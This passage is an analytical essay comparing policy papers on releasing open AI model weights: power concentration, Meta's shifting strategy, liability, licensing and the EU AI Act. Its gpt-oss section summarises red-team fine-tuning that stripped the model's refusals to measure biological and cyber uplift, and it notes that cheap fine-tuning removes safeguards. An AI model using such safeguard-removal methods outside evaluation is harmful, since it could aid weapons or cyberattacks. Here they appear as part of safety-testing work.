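| Development | More people help to design and build AI | The largest and most direct gain: outsiders can study and change the model | Computing power, data, training and technical support |
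| Use | More people can benefit from AI | Versions adapted to different needs | Interfaces that need no technical skill |
| Profits | More people share the money AI makes | Lower payments to the developer, and more competition for it | Taxes or other means of redistribution |
| Governance | The public influences decisions about AI | The smallest gain, mostly for developers and researchers | Democratic control over companies' decisions |

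Seger and colleagues expect open release to spread influence only to a limited extent, even over AI development. Few outsiders can afford to work on the most capable models. The original developer can copy the improvements that others make to its model and hire people who already know its tools, so it may later regain much of the influence it gave up. Open-source communities also don't fully represent the public. Seger and colleagues say these communities are often better than technology companies at including different kinds of people, but the wider AI community is still fairly uniform in wealth, culture, gender and geography.

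One argument in the position papers about who uses AI is that people can benefit from a system without operating it. A drug-discovery model that could also design poisons might be limited to a few approved users, while the medicines it helps create go to everyone. This arrangement works well for medicines but less well for a chatbot or a programming assistant, because people benefit from those by operating them.

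Profits would spread further if states taxed and redistributed them, or if the people whose work went into the training data were paid. Seger and colleagues also mention a windfall clause, a company's binding promise to give away profits that amount to a substantial share of world economic output.

### Public control without public weights

Because open release does least for governance, Seger and colleagues propose other ways to give the public a say. The simplest is to use an online platform such as Pol.is, which can collect and summarise many opinions cheaply. In a citizens' assembly, which takes longer, members chosen by lot to resemble the affected population deliberate on a question such as whether to release a model. Meta had already run several national and international exercises of this kind, and in 2023 OpenAI was funding experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules an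 AI system should follow.

A company can ignore an assembly's advice, however, unless it has bound itself in advance. Some of the proposals would therefore change who controls the company:

- A public benefit corporation has clearer legal grounds for putting the public good ahead of its shareholders' returns, though it doesn't have to involve the public.
- A "golden share" can outvote all other shares. A trust set up for a public purpose would hold it, and the committee running the trust would be elected or chosen by lot.
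- An oversight board could consist of members of the public chosen by lot. Alternatively, a randomly chosen group could elect the board from a list drawn up by, for instance, state governors. Two or three board members might have to vote as a public poll or a citizens' assembly had decided.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation in 2023, and three years later it still chose for itself which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Being a public benefit corporation therefore does little to give others a say in a company's decisions. A golden share or an elected board would do more, but a company's owners have little reason to accept either voluntarily.

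Seger and colleagues also suggest regulation by democratic governments, which could require developers to get authorisation before releasing a large model. They want open-source communities, academics and civil society to help write the rules so that the industry doesn't capture the regulator. But regulation moves control from companies to a state, and Eiras and colleagues fear a government with a monopoly on AGI as much as a company with one. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. American voters can in principle punish their government for such a decision, but a Brazilian company that relied on the models can't. None of these proposals would have let that company carry on regardless of the decision, as a downloaded copy would.

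### What stays concentrated

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, doubted that openness spreads power. They found that a few companies own most of what is needed to build and run a large AI system, however many models are public. Their argument had little to do with misuse, and they took no position on whether openness is good or bad in general. Widder and colleagues published a version of the work in *Nature* in 2024, again concluding that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power.

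Computing power is the clearest limit on how far open release spreads control over AI. Developers do most training with CUDA, proprietary Nvidia software that works only on Nvidia's chips. Running a popular service can cost even more than training the model behind it. Widder and colleagues cite one rough estimate that ChatGPT used more computing power every week than training GPT-4 had. Someone can rent the hardware to run one copy of Llama 2 for a few dollars an hour, but almost no one can afford to offer a service to millions of people.

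Anyone can download Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but turning it into a good training set takes a lot of work. The builders of BLOOM combined 498 datasets and filtered them partly by hand. Even non-profits depend on larger organisations. EleutherAI, which publishes its data as well as its models, received money and access to Amazon's computers through Stability AI and Hugging Face.

Widder and colleagues also explain how a company gains from giving software away. Meta created PyTorch, the free software in which most academic AI researchers build their models, and still helped to pay for it after handing it to a foundation. Three of PyTorch's four lead contributors worked for Meta, and the fourth used to. Because so many outsiders build with PyTorch, Meta can easily put their work into its own products. Google's equivalent, TensorFlow, brings in paying customers because it runs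 especially well on the chips that Google rents out.

People with few resources may have reason to distrust openness. Paul Azunre, founder of the open-source project Ghana NLP, warned African researchers that an "open source" movement led by rich technology companies could become another way to exploit them. The Māori organisation Te Hiku Media uses its own licence to keep guardianship of its language data, since many indigenous people lack the means to profit from data that everyone can use.

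Widder and colleagues began their study after noticing that some of the companies lobbying hardest to exempt open-source AI from regulation were those that openness was supposed to threaten. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that smaller firms lose, because Meta can gain from a release that also helps a start-up. Much of the paper also compares openness with a truly democratic AI industry, which open weights obviously don't create. Publishing a model still gives outsiders more than keeping it closed would, and Widder and colleagues accept that openness is necessary but not sufficient for a more equal industry.

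The concern about ownership has persisted even though newer models have replaced those of 2023. Brookings, the Washington think tank, argues that the companies that shaped the online platform era are using the same resources to control AI.

### Whether equal access creates a balance of power

Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 helps show how much power a copy of the weights confers. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that the model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 408 gigabytes and would fit on six of the 80-gigabyte processors Meta used for Llama 2. At $1.80 an hour each, the February 2024 price Kapoor and colleagues used, the six would cost about $11 an hour.

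Renting the six processors needed to run one copy of an openly released model is cheap. Suppose that a regulator can rent 600 of these processors and a company it supervises has 600,000. The regulator can then run 100 copies of the model and the company 100,000. The regulator has gained a lot from the release if it had nothing comparable before, but the company can still run a thousand times as many copies because it has a thousand times as many processors.

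Whether it matters that weaker parties can run fewer copies of a model depends on the task. A hundred copies may be enough to check a company's accounts or find a flaw in its safety report, but they are too few to match a rival that uses its copies to do research around the clock or talk to millions of people. Open weights therefore help weaker parties most with tasks that need only a few good answers, including some attacks.

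Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that he compares concentrated AI only with widely distributed AI. He leaves out the case in which everybody has access but some have far more computing power, although he describes an auction in which users would bid for computing power.

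Equal access doesn't guarantee safety. Two sides with the same model keep each other in check only if defending is about as easy as attacking, or if the victim can identify the attacker and retaliate. Shevlane and Dafoe showed that the balance between attack and defence varies between fields, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to favour attackers in the short term. As Zuckerberg's 2024 letter assumed, extra computing power can help a large institution find software flaws before a criminal does, but the institution still has to get the repairs to users. Similarly, running more copies of a model can't replace vaccinating people against a pathogen.

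In their discussion of the near and mid term, Eiras and colleagues argue that would-be bioterrorists mainly lack materials and laboratories, which AI doesn't provide, and that AI is poor at inventing new cyberattacks. They allow that this could change. The argument for spreading control through open release depends on AGI being powerful enough for a monopolist to upset the balance between governments and companies, yet fairly harmless in the hands of a terrorist. It would be strange to assume that such a powerful system would help attackers as little as the models of 2024 did.

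Eiras and colleagues want governments to leave developers free to publish their models, but don't propose requiring them to. A company whose model gave it unprecedented power would have a strong reason to keep that model to itself. Open release could then balance power only if another developer trained an equally good model and released it openly.

### Meta's course after the letter

A developer's reasons for openness can change quickly, as Meta's have since. In 2025 the company hired a new research team and prioritized models it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. The 2024 letter had explained that Meta could give Llama away because selling access wasn't its business, a reason that no longer held once Meta planned to sell access. Nolan reported that by July 2025 Zuckerberg was also citing safety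 as a reason for restraint.

Meta launched the new team's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but kept its weights private. It offered the API only to selected partners, which made Muse Spark more restricted than rival models sold to anyone (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

Meta changed direction again in August. Alongside an essay by Zuckerberg, it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card, and announced that it would open a stronger one. Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Zuckerberg warned against leaving superintelligence to a few companies or governments. He also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Llama 2's licence had forbidden users to train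 other language models on Llama's answers.

Meta still decided case by case whether to publish a model's weights. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model. By then it had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intended to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

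People who had already downloaded Llama lost nothing by this and can keep using and changing it for as long as they like. But they had no say in whether Meta would give them a better model, and a model that was strong in 2024 is weak by the standards of 2026. Open weights let users keep what they have, but the developer still controls what comes next. Meta's decision to publish one model and withhold a better one also illustrates, on a small scale, the difficulty with the balance-of-power argument.

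### Reliance on Chinese developers

While Meta hesitated, Chinese companies took the lead in open models. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as open-weight models that rivalled the best American systems. The success of Moonshot and DeepSeek, both start-ups, weakens the claim by Widder and colleagues that only a few large technology corporations can build and run such systems, although Chinese developers can draw on state investment and subsidised computing.

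Open models have given American users some independence from American companies. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to defend itself is a good example of what Kapoor and colleagues meant by letting more people decide what a model may do. Rules set by OpenAI and its closed competitors got in Hugging Face's way, but it could use a model to which those rules didn't apply.

These users also now depend on developers in another country. Eiras and colleagues describe how Chinese law bars AI services from producing illegal or untruthful content and sets conditions for their training data. The law doesn't seem to single out open models. A company that downloads a Chinese model accepts the choices its developer made under those rules, unless it retrains the model to behave differently.

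Zuckerberg's response combines two aims that are hard to reconcile, distributing superintelligence widely and keeping the United States ahead of China. Fortune reports that he presents Meta's open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. An open American model might win users back from Chinese ones, but every Chinese company and government agency with the right hardware could also run it, so it can't preserve a technical lead as a closed model might.

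Users are safer when several developers publish good models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon all had recent ones by the end of 2026. If one of them stopped, its users could move to another developer's next model, though they would have to repeat their fine-tuning. They would be much worse off if most of the Chinese developers stopped together, either because their government told them to or because publishing was no longer profitable. On 3 December, by Raschka's measure, the best American open model was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one.

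## What the papers recommended and where they agreed

None of the papers recommends that governments impose a general ban on open weights or that developers be required to publish every model. Seger and colleagues sum up their advice as "make open-source decisions with care", which few people would oppose. The papers differ over what that care should involve, who should enforce it and who should pay if a release goes wrong.

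### Testing a model before release

Seger and colleagues want developers to rigorously assess the risks before releasing a highly capable model, and to do so more thoroughly if they plan to publish the weights. The assessment should cover what someone could do after removing the safeguards and fine-tuning the model, so outside testers need to be able to fine-tune it too. If a safeguard is easy to remove, it is often better for the model to lack the dangerous ability. For later versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, Stability AI removed inappropriate content from the training data instead of relying on a removable filter.

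In their long paper, Eiras and colleagues also recommend safety tests, including attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, but only where practical and proportionate. They want developers, before building a model, to discuss with the people it may affect whether to build it and whether to publish it. Both the tests and the discussions would be voluntary.

Kapoor and colleagues ask developers to state which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to the companies that build on the model, because nobody has settled who is responsible for what. They ask researchers to study added risk, but don't ask developers to assess a model's risks before release. This leaves a gap, since outside researchers can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

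In October 2023, Partnership on AI (PAI) recommended initially restricting access only for frontier models. A year later, *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) offered a checklist for the open release of "advanced" models, and PAI wrote another for frontier models available through restricted APIs and hosted services. A developer can therefore change the advice it gets by classifying its model as advanced rather than frontier. *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a reply to the US government's consultation on open weights, still calls for measures to reduce the risks of all foundation models, including those released openly.

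### Who decides, and whether releases need a government licence

Seger and colleagues doubt that every developer will test its models properly and act on bad results without outside pressure. Governments could require risk assessments, make developers report dangerous abilities and give official auditors access before release. They could also require developers to get a licence before release, or fine them afterwards. Seger and colleagues argue for enforcement, but they present these measures as options and don't recommend a particular mix.

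Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others argued in a Stanford HAI policy brief of December 2023 that licensing would probably harm open developers disproportionately. They added that the proposals of the time would miss the best-documented harms, because those proposals applied to models that take a great deal of computing to train, whereas the image generators that people used to make sexual images of children and of unconsenting adults took far less. This second point is a good objection to licensing based on the computing used in training, but it doesn't apply to licensing based on what tests show a model can do.

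Kapoor and colleagues put the point more cautiously two months later. They don't discuss licensing by name, but they say governments need sufficient justification to impose heavy compliance burdens on open developers. Eiras and colleagues go further and oppose any regulation of open-source development, because they think legal uncertainty could suppress a fragile community. They cite the joint paper by GitHub, Hugging Face and four other organisations among the texts that ask lawmakers to treat open-source AI differently, so that contributors don't face compliance costs they can't bear.

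Both sides worry that large companies will shape the rules for their own benefit. Seger and colleagues warn that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage, and Eiras and colleagues expect closed AI to encourage lobbying and regulatory capture. To counter this, Seger and colleagues want open-source communities to have a central part in writing standards, and Stanford HAI similarly wants governments to consult those communities directly before imposing liability or watermarking duties.

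### Liability for what users do

Seger and colleagues discuss liability rules under which a developer might have to pay for harm it could reasonably have foreseen or could have avoided by taking due care. Much of the relevant law already exists, including rules on negligence, defective products and abnormally dangerous activities. They cite as precedent a 1999 ruling that gun makers had a duty to reduce the chance of their products reaching people likely to misuse them, but New York's highest court rejected that duty in the same case in 2001.

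Seger and colleagues also acknowledge that a victim may be unable to prove that a particular model caused the harm, especially when a criminal's decision comes between the release and the injury. And a lawsuit comes too late to stop the release. They therefore see liability as a supplement to regulation rather than a substitute.

Kapoor and colleagues object that open developers would find it hard or impossible to take responsibility for how other people use their models. Stanford HAI adds that closed developers can bear such risks more easily because they control how people use their models. Some of them had already promised to protect their customers against copyright claims.

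This objection is strongest against duties that begin after release, because an open developer can't supervise other people's computers. It can test a model before publishing it, so a law that punished only careless testing would avoid much of the problem. Developers would still have to guess what a court would consider careful.

Eiras and colleagues would protect developers from liability for improper or illegal use of a model, unless the model as developed encourages such misuse or the developer obtained training data it knew or suspected to be illegal. If a developer's tests showed that a general-purpose model gives substantial help with making a poison, and the developer published it anyway without encouraging that use, a court applying the standard of Seger and colleagues could hold the developer responsible because the developer had foreseen the harm. Under the rule that Eiras and colleagues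 propose, the developer would probably not be liable.

Stanford HAI also describes a perverse incentive for developers to keep their training data secret. A developer that publishes its data is easier to sue for copyright infringement than one that used the same data without disclosing it. The brief cites a lawsuit against Stability AI over its use of the public LAION datasets. It suggests that a legal duty to disclose training data might help in some cases, so it does not oppose all regulation of developers.

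### Controls on distribution and use

For Seger and colleagues, the main control is on who gets a model and in what form, for example through staged release or a research API. Stanford HAI would put more effort into what it calls choke points, the later steps at which someone can still prevent the harm:

- For biological weapons, companies that sell biological sequences can screen their customers.
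- For disinformation, online platforms can limit how many people see it.
- For fraudulent emails, browsers and operating systems can block the harmful software that comes with them.
- For images of child abuse, governments can give more support to the organisations that combat them.

Eiras and colleagues take a similar view. They want laws against the improper use of models and point to existing controls on laboratory equipment and dangerous materials. Such controls also work against someone who uses a closed model, a leaked one or no model.

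Later controls work less well where an attacker doesn't need to buy or distribute anything. Breaking into a computer takes only a flaw that its owner hasn't fixed, such as those that GLM-5.3 exploited in Firefox. The case for relying on them is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

Several governments had also asked for watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as machine-made. Stanford HAI replied that the watermarks then available for language models didn't survive fine-tuning, so developers who released their models openly couldn't guarantee them. It thought tracking the origin of trustworthy material was more promising, because that requires only honest people to cooperate.

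### Which parts of a model to publish

Seger and colleagues want standards for when developers should release each component of a model, based on what people can do with each combination of components. They also want these standards to protect openness, since a developer that holds back weights might still safely publish other parts. They name several bodies that could contribute, including the US standards agency NIST and the Frontier Model Forum, although they note that the forum's members had generally not opened their most advanced models.

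Eiras and colleagues want developers who publish weights to publish much more, including training data, safety tests, training logs and copies of the model saved during training. They point out that the public training data of Pythia and Stable Diffusion has already helped researchers study bias, privacy and unsafe output. Kapoor and colleagues agree that weights alone are not enough for scientific research.

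Publishing more components can also add risk. Stanford HAI warns that hostile groups could use public data and code to train a harmful model even if they never got the original weights, so a law that applies only to weights may be poorly targeted. This concern applies mainly to groups that can afford the training. It supports Seger and colleagues' request for standards that consider components in combination, and it is a reason for caution about Eiras and colleagues' advice to publish nearly everything.

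### Who should pay for the research

Kapoor and colleagues want government-funded risk research to be independent of developers' interests. They note that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had already begun to measure the benefits. Seger and colleagues put more emphasis on governments' own ability to oversee developers, and call for immediate work on the costs and legal feasibility of the measures they list.

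Independence from industry is hard to achieve in this field. Philanthropic and university programmes supported the work by Kapoor and colleagues, but some of its authors worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. Eiras and colleagues began their work at a workshop that Meta organised, and thank the company for travel grants and logistical help, but say it had no editorial input. These connections show why Kapoor and colleagues asked for public money, though they don't refute either paper's arguments.

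### Points of agreement and disagreement

The authors agree about the facts of release more than about what anyone should do with them.

| Claim or question | Seger and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues, with Stanford HAI | Eiras and colleagues, long paper | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release is a gradient | Yes; "open or closed" is a false choice | Yes; two classes are a simplification | Yes; each component gets a grade | Yes |
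| Developers can't recall published weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, but closed models can leak too | Yes |
| Openness has done more good than harm so far | Yes, for most software and AI | Benefits are significant, but no overall balance | Yes | Partly |
| The risks need better study | Yes, before each release | Yes, especially the added risk | Yes, but public debate exaggerates them | Partly |
| Openness alone doesn't democratise AI | Yes | Not stated, though they see limits to what it spreads | Not stated; they stress its democratising effects | No |
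| What to do while evidence is missing | Assess first and consider safer forms of access | Restrict only with sufficient justification | Leave developers free to publish | No |
| Liability for misuse | Possible if the developer could have foreseen it | Would harm open developers | Only if the model encourages misuse | No |
| Government licensing | One option | Likely to harm open developers | Opposed | No |
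| Openness for far more capable models | Not at first, if risks outweigh benefits | Repeat the analysis as models improve | In favour | No |

Seger and colleagues say that the benefits of openness have so far outweighed the harm, as do Eiras and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues call the benefits significant but don't weigh them against the risks.

The papers agree that the risks need more study, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. If a risk had not been studied, Seger and colleagues would treat that as a reason for caution, while Kapoor and colleagues would treat it as a reason against restrictions.

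### One dangerous model under each set of rules

An invented case helps show how useful the papers' agreement is. Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose language model and tested whether it helps beginners do the laboratory work needed to make a known pathogen. Of 100 beginners with the model, 30 succeed, compared with 5 of 100 who have only the internet. The model refuses such requests by default, but cheap fine-tuning removes the refusals. One closed model is equally capable and has safeguards that usually work. No open model is nearly as capable.

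| Source of the advice | Should the company publish the weights? |
|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues | Almost certainly not at first |
| Partnership on AI | Not at first, if the model counts as frontier |
| Kapoor and colleagues | No answer, although the added risk is clearly high |
| Stanford HAI | No answer, but screen buyers of biological sequences |
| Eiras and colleagues | The company may decide for itself |

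Seger and colleagues write that a threat such as significant help with biological weapons could rule out open release. In that case, they would want the company to offer the model in some other way and reconsider open release once society has better defences.

Kapoor and colleagues would find strong evidence of added risk, because the model raises the success rate by 25 percentage points compared with using the internet alone, and the closed alternative usually refuses to help. But they say their six steps are not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. If the added risk is significant enough, they say governments can consider further action, such as strengthening the likely targets of an attack.

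The test result contradicts the view of Eiras and colleagues that AI adds little biological risk. But even if progress increases that risk, they recommend adding AI to the existing international controls on biology rather than restricting the model. They advise limiting access only for highly specialised biological tools. Their voluntary checklist might still lead a careful company to keep the model closed.

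If several equally capable open models were already available, withholding one more would prevent little harm. Kapoor and colleagues would then find a low added risk, and Seger and colleagues would have a much weaker case against release. The two groups would also agree about a model that showed no dangerous ability in thorough tests.

All the authors accept that release is irreversible, which is a good reason to test a model beforehand, and they would probably reach similar decisions in easy cases. Their agreement doesn't settle the difficult case of a model with a new and dangerous ability. Seger and colleagues would withhold a model that poses "significant threats" if the benefits don't outweigh them, and Kapoor and colleagues would consider intervening if the added risk is "significant enough", but neither paper specifies a threshold.

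### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b after an assessment that combined the main recommendations of both papers. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of biological or cyber capability, which follows the advice of Seger and colleagues to consider modified versions of a model. It also asked about marginal risk, specifically whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

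In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the tests at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with expert skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

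The biology training worked better than the cyber training. The fine-tuned model answered written questions about biological threats well but still fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level.

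The answer to the second question depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and the outside testers at SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. During the assessment, Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI tested these models itself and concluded that gpt-oss would no longer significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. SecureBio had already finished its work and didn't test them.

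One result fits that conclusion less well. Wallace and colleagues found that, even before the harmful fine-tuning, gpt-oss did significantly better than the rival open models on a new test based on unpublished laboratory procedures.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method, and gave them an early draft, unpublished details and a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One of the three urgent recommendations it rejected was to measure whether an open model could fill the gaps when a closed model refused to answer, which would have tested marginal risk quite directly. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless questions it used as substitutes for dangerous ones, so the comparison would have revealed little.

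The assessment followed only part of each paper's recommendations. OpenAI chose its reviewers and made the final decision itself, whereas Seger and colleagues wanted independent oversight, with government enforcement where the stakes were high. Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to examine existing defences and how easily those defences could be improved, but Wallace and colleagues measured added risk only by test scores. They acknowledged that other differences between models could matter, such as how easily people can run or fine-tune them.

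Even so, the case shows that developers can combine the two approaches. The developers of gpt-oss didn't have to choose between them, because the model seemed acceptable both on its own and compared with other models. A harder case would be a model that reached the High level when an equally dangerous one was already public. Wallace and colleagues say developers should consider total as well as added risk, so that a series of small steps doesn't take open models to that level. They also expect that even small open models could reach it if progress continues, and that safe releases will then need new methods.

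Meta also adopted a formal framework for considering risk in its release decisions, introduced in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025). The company had promised the framework at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. But Casper and colleagues found that tests like OpenAI's were still rare in August 2026.

### Contacts between the authors and their later work

The authors knew one another's work well. Peter Cihon and Stella Biderman commented on the Seger paper and co-wrote the Kapoor paper. Three of the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined were written wholly or partly by Seger and her co-authors: the Seger paper itself, Julian Hazell's study of spear phishing, and Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone's study of voice-cloning scams. The dispute over evidence was therefore, to some extent, a review of one group's research by another.

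A paper by a large group doesn't show exactly what each author thinks. Seger and colleagues state that being an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim, and Eiras and colleagues include a similar disclaimer. The same caution applies to the authors' later joint writing.

By 2026, Elizabeth Seger, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani had all helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. The report calls for developers to evaluate risks before an open release, much as Seger had in 2023. It also discusses marginal risk in much the way Kapoor and Bommasani had asked for in 2024.

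Seger and Bommasani, leading authors from opposite sides of the debate, also co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues. They therefore shared an account of the problem, but they had not agreed on how much added risk should stop a release.

### What became law or practice

The European Union's AI Act gave open-source developers part of what they wanted. In December 2023, Stanford HAI understood that the Act would exempt open models trained with fewer than 10^25 computing operations. In May 2024, Eiras and colleagues described the remaining duties as mainly about transparency, such as documenting where the training data came from.

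The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts developers of models with a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

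OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b using about 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at ordinary training precision. That gives an upper estimate of about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, so the model would fall below the law's threshold. The law's first test is how much computing a developer used, not what the model can do after harmful fine-tuning. Seger and colleagues would have put more weight on testing for those capabilities, and Stanford HAI had already pointed out that image generators can do serious harm with far less computing.

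The United States moved away from binding rules on open weights. President Biden's order of October 2023 required some developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, as Eiras and colleagues note. It also led to NTIA's report, which recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them, much as Kapoor and colleagues had advised. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, his government decided who could use certain powerful closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This was the closest thing to the licensing that Seger and colleagues had listed as an option, but it applied to models that their developers could still withdraw.

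Government research has come closer to what Kapoor and colleagues asked for. Britain's AISI and the US government's CAISI both tested GLM-5.2 and compared it with closed models, which produced evidence that didn't depend on a developer's account. Z.ai had already published the weights, so the results came too late to affect that release, but they could help defenders prepare and inform decisions about later models.
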